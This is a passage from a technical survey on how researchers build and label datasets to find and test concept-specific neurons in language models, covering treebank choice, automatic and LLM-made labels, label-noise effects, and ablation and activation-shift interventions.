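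Gurnee and colleagues name the Penn Treebank in their text but EWT in their table of datasets. The table is almost certainly right, because the labels include NOUN, nsubj:pass and Tense_Past, which are UD labels. The Penn Treebank uses tags such as NN and VBD, and its trees don't use names like nsubj:pass for grammatical relations.

The dataset's size also fits EWT. It has 281,044 tokens, about 1.1 for each of EWT's 254,820 words, which is plausible for a tokenizer that splits some words into pieces. The newspaper part of the Penn Treebank is more than four times as large.

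The mistake is easy to make, since both corpora are in English, come from the same distributor and have "treebank" in their names. Someone who tried to repeat the study from the text alone would pay for a licence to the wrong corpus, then search 1989 newspaper articles for neurons that the original study found using emails and reviews. If the neurons didn't match, they would naturally conclude that the finding had failed. They would also have no reason to suspect that the original data might overlap with the Enron emails in the Pile.

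The citation for the supertags contains a similar mistake. For CCGbank, Durrani and colleagues cite Hockenmaier's paper on creating a German CCGbank, but they studied English models, so they must have used the English corpus.

To prevent such confusion, a study should give the full name of the treebank, its release number, the number of sentences left in each split after filtering, and a few labelled examples. The release number matters because labels change between releases. Size can also vary between versions. LDC's original EWT has 254,830 tokens, while the current UD version has 254,820 words. A file listing the identifier of every sentence used is better than any description.

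### Holmes as a catalogue

Researchers who need a less common concept than tense or number can start with *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark contains 208 English datasets on 66 phenomena in morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. Some of the datasets come from OntoNotes, EWT and BLiMP. Others cover topics that probing studies have rarely examined, such as negation, speculation and the rhetorical structure of a text.

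To build the benchmark, Waldis and colleagues searched about 28,000 papers and reviewed 274 probing studies. These studies covered 289 tasks and 161 language models, but tested very few of the possible combinations of task and model. Part-of-speech tagging was the most widely tested task, but had been tried on only 23% of the models. A researcher who picks a less familiar dataset is therefore likely to have few earlier results to compare with.

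The benchmark measures how well a linear probe can predict each label from a model's last layer. It repeats each test with five random seeds and reports selectivity. Across 59 models, morphology and syntax were easier to predict than meaning, reasoning or discourse. In a comparison of small models, those that use context on both sides of a word did better than left-to-right ones. These results describe whole layers, and several features of the design would have to change before the benchmark was suitable for finding single neurons.

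First, it uses only the last layer, which in a left-to-right model mainly prepares the prediction of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found many of their clearest neurons for linguistic and contextual features in the middle layers, which a search of the last layer would miss.

Many of the datasets also label phrases or whole sentences, for which the benchmark averages the activations. Averaging leaves very little of the signal from a single neuron that fires on one word of a long sentence, though a whole-layer probe can combine hundreds of these weakened signals.

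For classification tasks, the benchmark also reports one F1 score averaged over all the labels in a dataset, which hides differences between labels. A score of 0.7 for parts of speech could include one label that a single neuron detects perfectly and another that no neuron detects at all. The negative examples are whatever else the dataset contains, and were not chosen to separate a concept from closely related ones. Where the original data had no fixed split, Waldis and colleagues divided the examples 70/10/20, which doesn't by itself prevent the same words or documents from appearing in both the training and test sets.

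Researchers can still use Holmes to find out which corpus a phenomenon's labels came from, then return to that corpus for the positions of the labelled words. They can then record activations in every layer, choose their own negative examples and split the data by document. The benchmark's score is still useful as a first filter. If a probe with access to a whole layer can't predict a label in any comparable model, a search for one neuron is unlikely to succeed, though the information might still be present in an earlier layer.

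## Labels made by software and language models

Hand-annotated corpora have few examples of some concepts, such as indirect objects, and no labels for others, such as politicians' names or the numerators of fractions. Adding labels by hand is slow. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) describes manual annotation as the gold standard for subtle judgements, but as hard to extend beyond thousands of tokens. Many researchers therefore use software, which can label millions of tokens from any source, but its mistakes become part of the dataset.

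### Taggers and rules

A tagger is a program that gives every word a label, usually after training on a hand-annotated corpus. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* probed translation models on sentences from their own training data, which had no grammatical labels. It labeled 20,000 training sentences and 4,000 test sentences with the taggers MXPOST for English, TreeTagger for French and LoPar for German.

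A probe on a translation model's neurons matched 93.5% of the part-of-speech tags that an automatic tagger gave to English words, but giving each word its most common tag matched 91.6%. If the tagger mislabelled 3% of the words, its error rate would be larger than the probe's 1.9-point gain. It is therefore hard to tell from these labels how much information the neurons add beyond the word itself.

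Some labels can be made without a tagger. The same study looked for neurons that track a word's position in the sentence, which a program can find by counting. Gurnee and colleagues labelled capital letters, digits and spaces with regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters. These labels are almost free of errors because the characters define the concept. Rules for grammatical concepts are much less reliable. For example, a rule that labels every word ending in "ed" as a past-tense verb would include "bed" and miss "took".

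An accurate labeling rule also doesn't guarantee that a matching neuron exists. Gurnee and colleagues tried labels for particular prefixes and suffixes. Probes on a few neurons did poorly, although a probe on many neurons was fairly accurate. They suggest that a dedicated neuron is unnecessary when a token's input vector already contains the information.

A program that recognises programming languages labelled the source code, and the dataset includes only files for which the program's confidence was above 90%. This threshold removes many wrong labels, but it probably also removes short files and files that mix languages, so a neuron for Python may score better on this dataset than on code in general.

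### Names from a database

For facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues used Wikidata, a free database that lists properties such as a person's occupation. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Extract every person whose occupation Wikidata lists.
2. If several people share a name, keep the entry with the most properties.
3. Search the test part of the Pile for the names, and drop any name that occurs only once.
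4. Cut each passage so that it ends with the name and has at most 128 tokens.
5. Keep at most three passages per name, so that no individual dominates.

The second step can produce wrong labels. A paper that mentions the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan would probably become an example of "athlete", because the basketball player has the longer entry. This passage would lower the score of a neuron that used the context correctly and raise the score of one that responded only to the name. The limit of three passages per name keeps the effect of each mislabeled name small, but it doesn't measure how many names are mislabeled.

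### Automatically tagged word senses

*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) uses sentences from OneSec, a collection in which a program tagged one word per sentence with its sense in the dictionary WordNet. The resulting dataset covers 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones.

For 1,344 of the concepts, the negative sentences don't contain the word. A neuron that responds to "note" in any sense would therefore get a perfect score for "note" meaning a reminder. For the other 297, called homograph concepts, the negatives contain the same word with a different meaning, such as "note" in the musical sense.

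For each neuron, Suau and colleagues ranked sentences by the neuron's highest activation in each one. They scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every positive sentence ranks above every negative one. They counted a concept as acquired if the model's best neuron scored at least 0.997, or 0.985 for homographs. They chose these cut-offs because the resulting counts best predicted how well models did on other language tasks. The large version of RoBERTa acquired 197 of the 1,344 easier concepts but only 15 of the 297 homographs.

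Wrong labels may have lowered the count for homographs, although telling two senses apart is also harder than spotting a word. Suppose there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, and 2% of each have the wrong label. Even a neuron that separated the two senses perfectly would then have an average precision of about 0.974, which is below the cut-off.

OneSec assumes that a word keeps the same sense throughout a Wikipedia category, so its sense labels are closely tied to topic. A neuron that responds to texts about music could be mistaken for one that recognises the musical sense of "note".

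### Tagging the text a neuron prefers

Researchers can also start from a neuron and label only the text that activates it. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, fed 82 million sentences to BERT and kept the 10,000 with the highest average activation for each of its 9,216 neurons. A tagger then labeled the parts of speech, and a pattern-mining program listed the most common words and sequences of tags.

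Oba and colleagues concluded that one neuron in the third layer responds to people's names, because the most frequent words in its top sentences included "william", "john" and "edward". It could look like a neuron for nouns in general, since nouns made up 91.7% of the words in those sentences, compared with 27.7% in the whole collection. A preference for short text may also explain some of the difference, because very short pieces of text are often titles or names. The neuron's top sentences averaged 3.8 words, against 18.9 overall. Nouns also made up 67.5% of the words in the top sentences of another neuron, which the researchers named for its preference for short sentences.

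The tags made the pattern visible, and reading the words corrected the label. However, the 10,000 top sentences don't show how many nouns fail to activate the neuron, so measuring its recall also requires tags on ordinary text.

### Concepts taken from the model

The methods so far start from human categories, at least for the tags. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead grouped words by their BERT activations. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and repeatedly merged the most similar ones until 1,000 groups remained in each layer. Comparing every pair of words takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 words, so they left out very frequent words and closed classes such as determiners.

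Three annotators examined 279 groups from the last layer and found 87.1% of them meaningful, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.61. They used 174 different labels, 152 of them about meaning and only one about syntax. Some groups were finer than the categories in any standard tagset. For example, BERT separated decimal numbers in percentages from those in sums of money, while the Penn Treebank has one tag for both.

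Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 groups with existing tags, counting a match when at least 90% of a group's words had the same tag. Parts of speech matched 30% of the groups, semantic tags 10%, supertags 9% and chunks 6%. Merging the parts of speech into nine classes raised their matches to 50%, but merging tags can't reduce the number of matches. They left out the closed classes, whose words have the clearest grammatical roles, so the low figures for syntax probably understate what BERT represents.

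Naming groups by hand limited the study to a single layer. A year later, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, gave the job to ChatGPT. They sent it the words in each group and asked for a short label, which let them name 39,000 groups in five models. Three people then judged a sample of 269 labels:

| Question | Result | Agreement (kappa) |
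|---|---|---|
| Is the label acceptable? | 90.7% yes | 0.71 |
| Is an acceptable label precise? | 75.1% yes | 0.34 |
| Is it at least as good as the human label? | 75.5% yes | 0.56 |

Because agreement on precision was low, the 75.1% is only a rough figure. ChatGPT was weakest on grammar. It labelled a group of third-person singular present-tense verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles", because the default prompt favoured labels based on shared meaning. Asking for a part of speech from the Penn Treebank gave better labels for such groups, but someone has to suspect a grammatical pattern before choosing that prompt.

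Mousi and colleagues then ranked neurons for the named groups by mean difference. In a BERT model trained to tag parts of speech, they found 17 groups of adverbs, such as adverbs of time and adverbs of degree. On average, 36% of a group's top ten neurons were also in the top ten for all adverbs. Two random lists of ten from 768 neurons would share about 1%, so chance does not explain the overlap. But the names don't reliably show what distinguishes the groups. Several groups of adjectives had the same name, and one was called "Adjectives with no clear category or theme".

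### How well current models annotate grammar

Recent models do much better than the ChatGPT of 2023. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, tested 48 models on nine tasks, mostly with older or informal English. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and models whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments refers to a group, an unspecified person or a specific person. The last row of the table gives Hartmann's results, and the other rows come from the benchmark.

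| Task | Best model (accuracy) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 139 detailed tags in 18th-century letters | about 97% | CLAWS, a dedicated tagger: 94.3% |
| Function of "like" in conversation | about 95% | Expert annotators: 98% |
| Identifying four Middle English nouns | over 99% | A professor: 99%; a postgraduate: 93% |
| Reference of "they" | 94.5% | Best person: 95.7%; majority vote: 86.2% |

The model's advantage was greatest on difficult text. On a letter with very irregular spelling, written by a lower-class woman, the top model was 96.3% accurate, compared with 77.4% for CLAWS. Hartmann also reports that Morin and Marttinen Larsson used GPT-5 to annotate more than 140,000 lines from a historical corpus, with 98–99% accuracy against their own labels.

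High accuracy can hide poor results on rare tags, and rare tags are often the reason for using a model. On the letters, the F1 score averaged over tags was about 87%, ten points below the accuracy. Adding a set of labelled letters to the prompt raised this average by about ten points more than adding the tagset's full guidelines did, with little change in accuracy. Making a few dozen examples of a rare tag by hand may therefore be a better use of time than writing longer instructions.

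Most of these tests gave the model a word and asked for its label. Finding the relevant words is harder. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), the best of three models reached an F1 of 0.497 at marking names, compared with 0.741 between human annotators. On one set of English sentences, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, so its precision was at most 54%. All three models date from 2025, and two are small, low-cost versions, so current models may do better. For a probing dataset, it still seems safer to ask about each word separately than for a list of positives.

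Some apparent errors are disagreements about the annotation scheme. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3 was 72.6% accurate on one value of grammatical case, compared with 94.4% for a dedicated tool. Gemini often labeled words by their function in the sentence, while the reference labels followed their written form. Researchers who used Gemini's labels to search for neurons would be looking for a somewhat different concept under the same name.

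Dedicated taggers are also much cheaper than language models. The Arabic tool is free and at least 1,000 times as fast. Tichý and colleagues paid between \$0.00002 and \$0.28 per label, so labelling every word of a 250,000-word treebank at those prices would cost between \$5 and \$70,000. The cheapest model was also the least accurate at correcting learners' prepositions, with 87.3% compared with 93.6% for the best. A tagger is usually enough for parts of speech in modern English, but a language model is more useful for concepts that no tagger covers.

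A study that uses a language model to label its data should publish the labels, along with the model's version and the prompt. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce the labels, because companies retire their models and the same model can give different answers on different runs.

### What label errors do to a perfect neuron

Suppose that a tag applies to 0.5% of tokens. The tagger finds 90% of them and wrongly tags 0.3% of the rest. A neuron fires on every token that truly has the concept and on no others. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the counts are:

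| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 450 | 298 |
| Not tagged | 50 | 99,202 |

The neuron's measured precision is 450/500, or 90%. Its measured recall is 450/748, or 60%, and its F1 is 72%. Yet the neuron fires on exactly the right tokens, and the tagger labels 99.65% of the tokens correctly.

In general, a perfect neuron's precision equals the tagger's recall, and its recall equals the tagger's precision. Its F1 is therefore the tagger's own F1 for that tag. The earlier formula for a neuron's precision also applies to the tagger, so with the same error rates, this ceiling drops quickly as the concept becomes rarer:

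| Share of tokens with the concept | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 94% | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 0.05% | 13% | 0.23 |

A neuron that fired on exactly the 748 tagged tokens would have a measured F1 of 1, although its true F1 would be 0.72. A search that ranks neurons by measured F1 would therefore place it above a neuron that fired on exactly the correct tokens.

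How much harm the errors do to a ranking depends on whether they follow a pattern. If they are unrelated to the activations, the difference in means shrinks by the same factor for every neuron:

$$\text{measured difference} = (p_1 - p_0) \times \text{true difference}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of tagged tokens that truly have the concept (60% in the example), and $p_0$ is the share of untagged tokens that have it (0.05%). All the differences fall by about 40%, so with enough data the order of the neurons stays the same. Automatic labels are therefore often good enough for finding candidates, even when they are too noisy for the final score. But if the tagger mistakes most capitalised words for names, neurons that respond to capital letters rise in the ranking.

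### The circularity objection

Another problem is that when one language model labels the data for probing another, the score may measure only agreement between the two models. They were probably trained on similar text and may categorize words in similar ways. If both classify "broken" in "a broken window" as a verb, a neuron in the probed model can match the labels perfectly even if a linguist would call the word an adjective.

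Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers built on BERT to tag the news text with parts of speech, chunks and supertags, then used those tags to judge BERT's own groups. Some of the 30% of groups that matched a part of speech may match because the tags and the groups came from the same activations.

Mousi and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the labels can affect probe accuracy. They trained probes on five models to recognise 17 groups of words formed by clustering BERT activations. Accuracy averaged 97% for BERT and between 92% and 96% for the others. BERT may represent these concepts better, but it also had an advantage because the words in each group already had similar BERT activations. A fair comparison would include groups from each of the five models.

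Checking the labels with a second language model helps only if the two models make different errors. Tichý and colleagues found that models from the same family mostly agreed more closely with each other than with other models on the grammatical number of Old English nouns. A model from another developer is a better check than one from the same family, and a person is better than either.

### Checking a sample by hand

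The usual answer to concerns about label errors is that people can check a sample by hand and measure the error. If they check 200 words tagged with a concept and find that 60% have it, the tagger's precision is between about 53% and 67%. A researcher can then judge whether a neuron's low recall comes from the neuron or from the labels.

The tagger's misses are harder to estimate. In the example, only about one in 2,000 untagged tokens has the concept, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain one or none. Sampling separately from each of the four cells in the table of counts is more efficient. Checking the 50 tokens on which the neuron fires without a tag would show that all of them have the concept. The researcher should also sample the 450 tokens on which the neuron and tagger agree, because they could both be wrong about some of them. To estimate the overall error rate, the researcher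 weights each cell's result by the cell's size.

At least two checkers should label each item before they see the tag or the activation. Human labels also contain mistakes. When Tichý and colleagues reviewed 318 "-ing" clauses, they found two errors and 15 possibly ambiguous cases in the reference labels, while the best model had disagreed with only six of those labels. In Hartmann's study, people's comments on the items they disagreed about exposed inconsistencies in his definitions. Checking a sample can therefore improve the definition of the concept, and the researcher then has to relabel the data.

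## Testing a neuron on other text and by intervention

Even perfect labels only show how a neuron behaves on the labelled text. The neuron may also respond to many things that the dataset doesn't contain. The labels describe the model's input, so they give no evidence about how the neuron affects the output. Researchers can therefore use a labelled dataset to find candidate neurons, but they need other text and experiments on the model to find out what those neurons mean.

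### The compound-word neurons

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a carefully built dataset of two-word expressions. They made it in five steps:

1. List the thousand most common pairs of alphabetical tokens in the test part of the Pile.
2. Drop any pair in which one word predicts the other with a probability of 0.3 or more.
3. Choose by hand 21 pairs that mean something different from their separate words, such as "living room" and "blood pressure".
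4. For each pair, collect 2,000 passages of 24 tokens that end with it. Add 4,000 that end with the first word and a different second word, and 4,000 that end with the second word after a different first word.
5. Probe the activations at the last token.

For "social security", the 8,000 near misses could include "social media" and "national security". A neuron that fires on every "security" would have 4,000 false positives, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of only 0.5. (The design implies 210,000 passages, but the finished dataset has 167,959, so some expressions probably had fewer examples.)

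Many neurons still scored almost perfectly. In a typical layer, one to five neurons stood out, but F1 scores stayed high throughout the top 50. Random mixtures of neurons scored lower, which suggests that the individual neurons matter. However, Gurnee and colleagues call this an easy task and suspect that context raised the scores. For example, passages about blood pressure are mostly medical, so a neuron that responds to medical text in general could score well.

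On ordinary text, some unrelated phrases activated the "social security" neurons more strongly than "social security" did. The "prime factors" neuron also fired on unrelated phrases in 300 million tokens, which the labelled dataset alone would not show. Someone who read only its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens would think it was a neuron for a German word fragment.

### Searching unlabelled text

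A simple rule shows how much text this check needs. If a trigger doesn't turn up in $N$ independent tokens, its true frequency is probably (with 95% confidence) below

$$\frac{3}{N}$$

A dataset of 10,000 examples drawn at random from ordinary text can rule out only triggers that occur more than about once in 3,300 tokens. With 300 million tokens, the limit is about once in 100 million. The compound-word dataset rules out less than a random sample of the same size would, because every example contains at least one of the two words.

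To find what triggers a neuron, it is better to read a random sample of activations from each of several strength bands, from just above the threshold to the maximum, than to read only the strongest. A neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens has 300,000 activations in 300 million tokens, and the 20 strongest are less than 0.01% of them. The strongest examples are still worth reading, but they can all come from one document or one odd word.

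It is also useful to test a neuron on text in which the concept should be rare. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this for their French neuron, which they found also fires on French names in text that isn't French. Many of their neurons for programming languages don't fire inside comments. A dataset that labels only whole passages would miss both exceptions, though neither makes the label useless.

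### Averages for each vocabulary item

A quicker check is to average the neuron's activation over all occurrences of each token in the vocabulary, then sort the tokens by that average. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to learn that their athlete neurons respond to sports in general. Each token appears once in the list, so frequent words can't dominate it as they do a random sample.

They also split the averages by context. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. A single average for "return" would have hidden this.

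Averages are much less useful for phrases. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on "factors" after "prime" and zero after any other word. If "prime factors" makes up 1% of the occurrences of "factors", the average is 0.04, and "factors" would rank low on the list. Listing the maximum beside the average would show the strong response.

### Prompts made from templates

A corpus can't show how a neuron responds to tokens that don't appear in the corpus. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, avoid this problem by inserting every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. They tested the method on 100 sparse autoencoder features, rather than neurons, in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. An AI agent used the activations to describe each feature, then revised the description after testing new prompts.

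In two examples, template prompts revealed activating tokens that were missing from the stored corpus examples and showed that some activations depended on the surrounding context. For a single feature, the template method processed 0.59 million token positions, compared with 4.72 million for a corpus scan. But corpus examples gave slightly better descriptions, scoring 91.4% compared with 88.5% for templates. The score combined how often the feature fired on prompts that matched the description with how often it stayed inactive on prompts that nearly matched.

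The same prompts would work for a neuron, with only the recorded activation changed. They would miss most compound words, though. The template "prime" plus a token finds "prime factors", but a researcher would have to suspect "prime" already to choose that template. Trying every pair from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take 2.5 billion prompts. Short prompts are also unlike normal text, so researchers should check any token they find this way in real sentences.

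### A second labelled corpus

Unlabelled text is good for finding false positives, but it doesn't show how many true examples the neuron misses. Researchers need a second labelled corpus to measure that, preferably in another genre, such as GUM for a neuron found in EWT.

The researcher first has to test the neuron on the second corpus with the threshold unchanged. If recall falls, for example from 90% to 60%, the researcher can try a new threshold. If this restores recall without adding many false positives, the neuron still separates the classes but has lower activations in the new genre. If no threshold works, the neuron probably responded partly to something specific to the first corpus. Recall and the false-positive rate are better for this comparison than precision, which also depends on how common the concept is in each corpus.

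GUM has about 21,000 words per genre, so a concept that covers 1% of words has roughly 210 examples in each genre. With a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. A two-point drop in fiction is within that margin, but a 20-point drop is a reason to revise the neuron's description, unless the two treebanks define the label differently.

### Altered text

Two genres can share the property that drives a neuron, such as the spelling of a word. Altering the text separates such properties. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) altered text to study units that seem tied to particular languages in Llama and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters. The units include MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

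For each unit, they measured the share of tokens in each language on which it was active, and rescaled these shares to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the rescaled share for language $k$. Entropy is low when most of a unit's activity falls on a few languages. A unit that is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and 1% of the tokens in every other language would therefore count as a Hindi unit.

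Next, they wrote languages such as Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters in one version of the text, and in another kept the original script but shuffled the words in each sentence. They selected the language units again for each version and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The similarity between text in the original script and the same text in Latin letters was typically below 0.3. The similarity between the romanised text and English was close to zero, so the models didn't simply treat the romanised text as English. Shuffling the words had much less effect, and the similarity was often above 0.7 for several languages with distinctive scripts, including Thai and Japanese. A neuron that detected Hindi as a language should respond to it in both scripts, so these units seem to depend more on script than on language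 or word order.

Verma and colleagues call the units for the two scripts almost disjoint, which is a little strong. Two lists of 100 units share 46 at a similarity of 0.3 and 82 at 0.7. The shuffled text is a good comparison because it shows that not every change to the text alters the lists this much. Unfamiliarity with romanised text doesn't seem to explain the result, since the larger models could translate it reasonably well and their lists also changed.

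These units are tied to whole languages, so the study doesn't show that neurons for number or tense depend on script. But researchers can test a grammatical neuron in the same way. They can put a past-tense verb in capitals, misspell it, or replace it with an invented verb, as in "Yesterday she blicked the ball". A neuron that fires on "blicked" can't depend on that verb having appeared in the training data, though it may still depend on the ending "ed". Researchers need to recheck the labels after each alteration, because shuffling can remove the context that makes "cut" a past-tense verb.

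### Encoded and used information

All these checks test what makes a neuron fire. A neuron encodes a concept if its activation predicts the label, and the model uses that information if changing the activation changes the output in the corresponding way. For example, a neuron could track whether a noun is plural, and score highly on a probe, even though the model uses other neurons to choose between "is" and "are".

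Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predict people's gender, their occupation and whether they are alive. But when they disabled single neurons of this kind, the model classified people almost as well as before. They suggest that the model may compute the fact earlier, with the neuron only responding to the result, or that other neurons may carry the same information.

A small effect from changing a neuron is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Setting a French neuron to zero in the model with 70 million parameters raised the prediction loss on French text by 8%, but doing the same in the model with 6.9 billion raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on other text barely changed. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, so one neuron can have a smaller effect even if its role is the same.

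A neuron's output can also reveal a role that its label doesn't cover. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied a neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the model's activations into scores for the next token. Neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lowercase ones. The lowercase exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

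What activates a unit often differs from what it promotes. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 215 autoencoder features with reliable descriptions of both, and judged them different in 70.7% of cases. In most of these cases the two were still related, as one would expect in a model that predicts the next word. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. The figure also depends on what counts as the same meaning, which another language model helped to decide. Still, the result is a good reason to describe what activates a unit and what it promotes separately, for neurons as well as features.

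### Changing gender, number and tense

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether multilingual BERT uses the neurons they had selected with their rankings. They gave the model complete sentences and changed those neurons on every word with the attribute. They then ran the remaining layers and read the word the model produced at each position.

They compared two interventions. Ablation sets the selected neurons to zero. The other method, which they call translation in the geometric sense, shifts each neuron towards its average for the opposite value:

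$$a_n' = a_n + \alpha_n\left(\mu_n(z') - \mu_n(z)\right)$$

Here $\mu_n(z)$ is the neuron's average for the current value, such as masculine, and $\mu_n(z')$ its average for the new one, such as feminine. They set the multiplier $\alpha_n$ to 8 for the top-ranked neuron and lower it to zero by the bottom of the ranking.

An output counted as a success if it kept the lemma but changed the value of the attribute being tested. In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" is a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" isn't. A separate error rate measured the share of outputs that differed from the original word for any reason.

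For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons from the mean-difference ranking succeeded for 37% of words, with an error rate of 49%, so about three quarters of the changed words changed in the intended way. Setting the same neurons to zero succeeded for 0%, with an error rate of 1%. Setting about 400 of the layer's 768 neurons to zero usually did not affect the output. When 600 to 700 were set to zero, most of the errors were meaningless punctuation.

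The success of the shifts varied a lot between attributes. The table gives the success rate at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Attribute | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 38% (30) | 34% (30) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 6% (90) | 11% (50) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish gender | 37% (50) | 33% (30) | 35% (60) |
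| Spanish number | 35% (60) | 25% (30) | 40% (80) |
| French tense | 13% (70) | 8% (70) | 15% (90) |

Interventions often needed fewer neurons in models trained on a single language. For grammatical number in French, shifting ten neurons in layer 2 of CamemBERT, a French model, succeeded for 51% of words, while shifting 60 neurons in multilingual BERT succeeded for 25%.

These results show that the selected neurons can control grammar, but the results come from very large changes to those neurons. Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on masculine words and 1.0 on feminine ones. A multiplier of 8 shifts it from 2.0 to –6.0, far past its feminine average, while setting it to zero moves it by only 2.0. The size of the change may therefore explain some of the gap between the two methods. Antverg and Belinkov also tried smaller multipliers, which produced few successes. The model probably also relies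 on many other neurons for gender, so that only an extreme change in 50 of them can outweigh the rest.

The mean-difference ranking usually did better than the linear and Gaussian rankings in this test, though it had usually done worse in probing. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it favours neurons that the model uses. But the comparison gives it an advantage. The size of each shift depends on the difference in means, and this ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first, so the activations of its top 50 neurons shift more than those of any other ranking. Scaling the shifts so that every ranking changes the activations by the same total amount would be fairer. In XLM-RoBERTa, the linear ranking did about as well even without this correction.

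### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

The 2025 study *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* disabled neurons in Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model. The study took its sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words tagged by part of speech. It cut sentences off partway and used the next word's part of speech as the label.

Many beginnings can be followed by more than one class of word, so each was tested with ten continuations written by GPT-4o-mini. A beginning was kept only if the next word had the same class in all ten continuations and in the original text. The final dataset excludes the generated text and has 2,000 beginnings followed by nouns, 2,000 by verbs, 500 by adjectives and 300 by adverbs.

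Using half of these, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the predicted word. In each layer, they took the 100 neurons that were most often among the top contributors for each class. A statistical test then removed those that contributed about equally to all four classes. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Finally, they disabled these neurons and measured how often the predicted word changed its class:

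| Class of the original prediction | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The gap is large, so the selected neurons clearly matter for the output, but it is less clear that they matter for grammar in particular. The researchers chose them partly because they contribute a lot to predictions, while most random neurons contribute little. Disabling any 5,228 influential neurons might do similar damage. The statistical test had discarded about 1,400 neurons that were also frequent top contributors, and these would have made a better control group.

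The figure of 5,228 is the total for all four classes, so the researchers apparently disabled the neurons for all four together. The results therefore don't show that noun neurons affect nouns more than verbs. Testing that would require disabling one class's neurons at a time and measuring the effect on each of the four classes.

The study also didn't measure whether the damaged model's other abilities were intact. If the model produced a random word, that word would often be a different part of speech, and this would count as evidence for part-of-speech neurons. Checking whether the output was still fluent and on topic would help to distinguish a change in grammar from a general breakdown.

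The choice of sentences is another limitation, because sentence beginnings that allow only one word class next often end in a word that signals it, such as "the" before a noun. Some of the selected neurons may respond to "the" rather than help predict a noun. Comparing different cues for the same class would help distinguish these cases.

### What the dataset needs for an intervention

A dataset for interventions needs sentences with both values of the concept, preferably in pairs that differ in nothing else. A researcher can then copy a neuron's realistic activation from one sentence to the other instead of inventing a value. The pairs also establish how the output should change. In the pairs of Arora and colleagues, for example, a successful change from singular to plural should make "are" more likely than "is".

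Each word also needs a lemma, because "made" and "prepared" are both in the past tense but only "made" is a form of the original word, "makes". The dataset should mark words that have the same form for both values of a feature, such as "cut" (present and past) or the Spanish adjective "grande" (masculine and feminine). An intervention could work on these words without changing their form, so they shouldn't count as failures.

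The original labels don't apply once the output changes, so the researcher has to label the new words. Antverg and Belinkov used spaCy, a free language-processing program, to find the new words' lemmas and grammatical values. This limited the interventions to English, Spanish and French, although the probing had covered nine languages. The program's mistakes can also look like effects of the intervention. For example, if it gives "niña" a different lemma from "niño", a correct change of gender counts as an error. Running the program on the unchanged model's output shows how many apparent changes come from its mistakes. When only a few words are expected, such as "is" and "are", the researcher can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives them.

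A general measure of quality can't replace these labels. Verma and colleagues took neurons tied to Hindi only in its native script and replaced their activations with averages from English text. The smallest Llama model then switched to writing fluent English. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell to 0.31 of its normal value, but this drop didn't reflect better Hindi.
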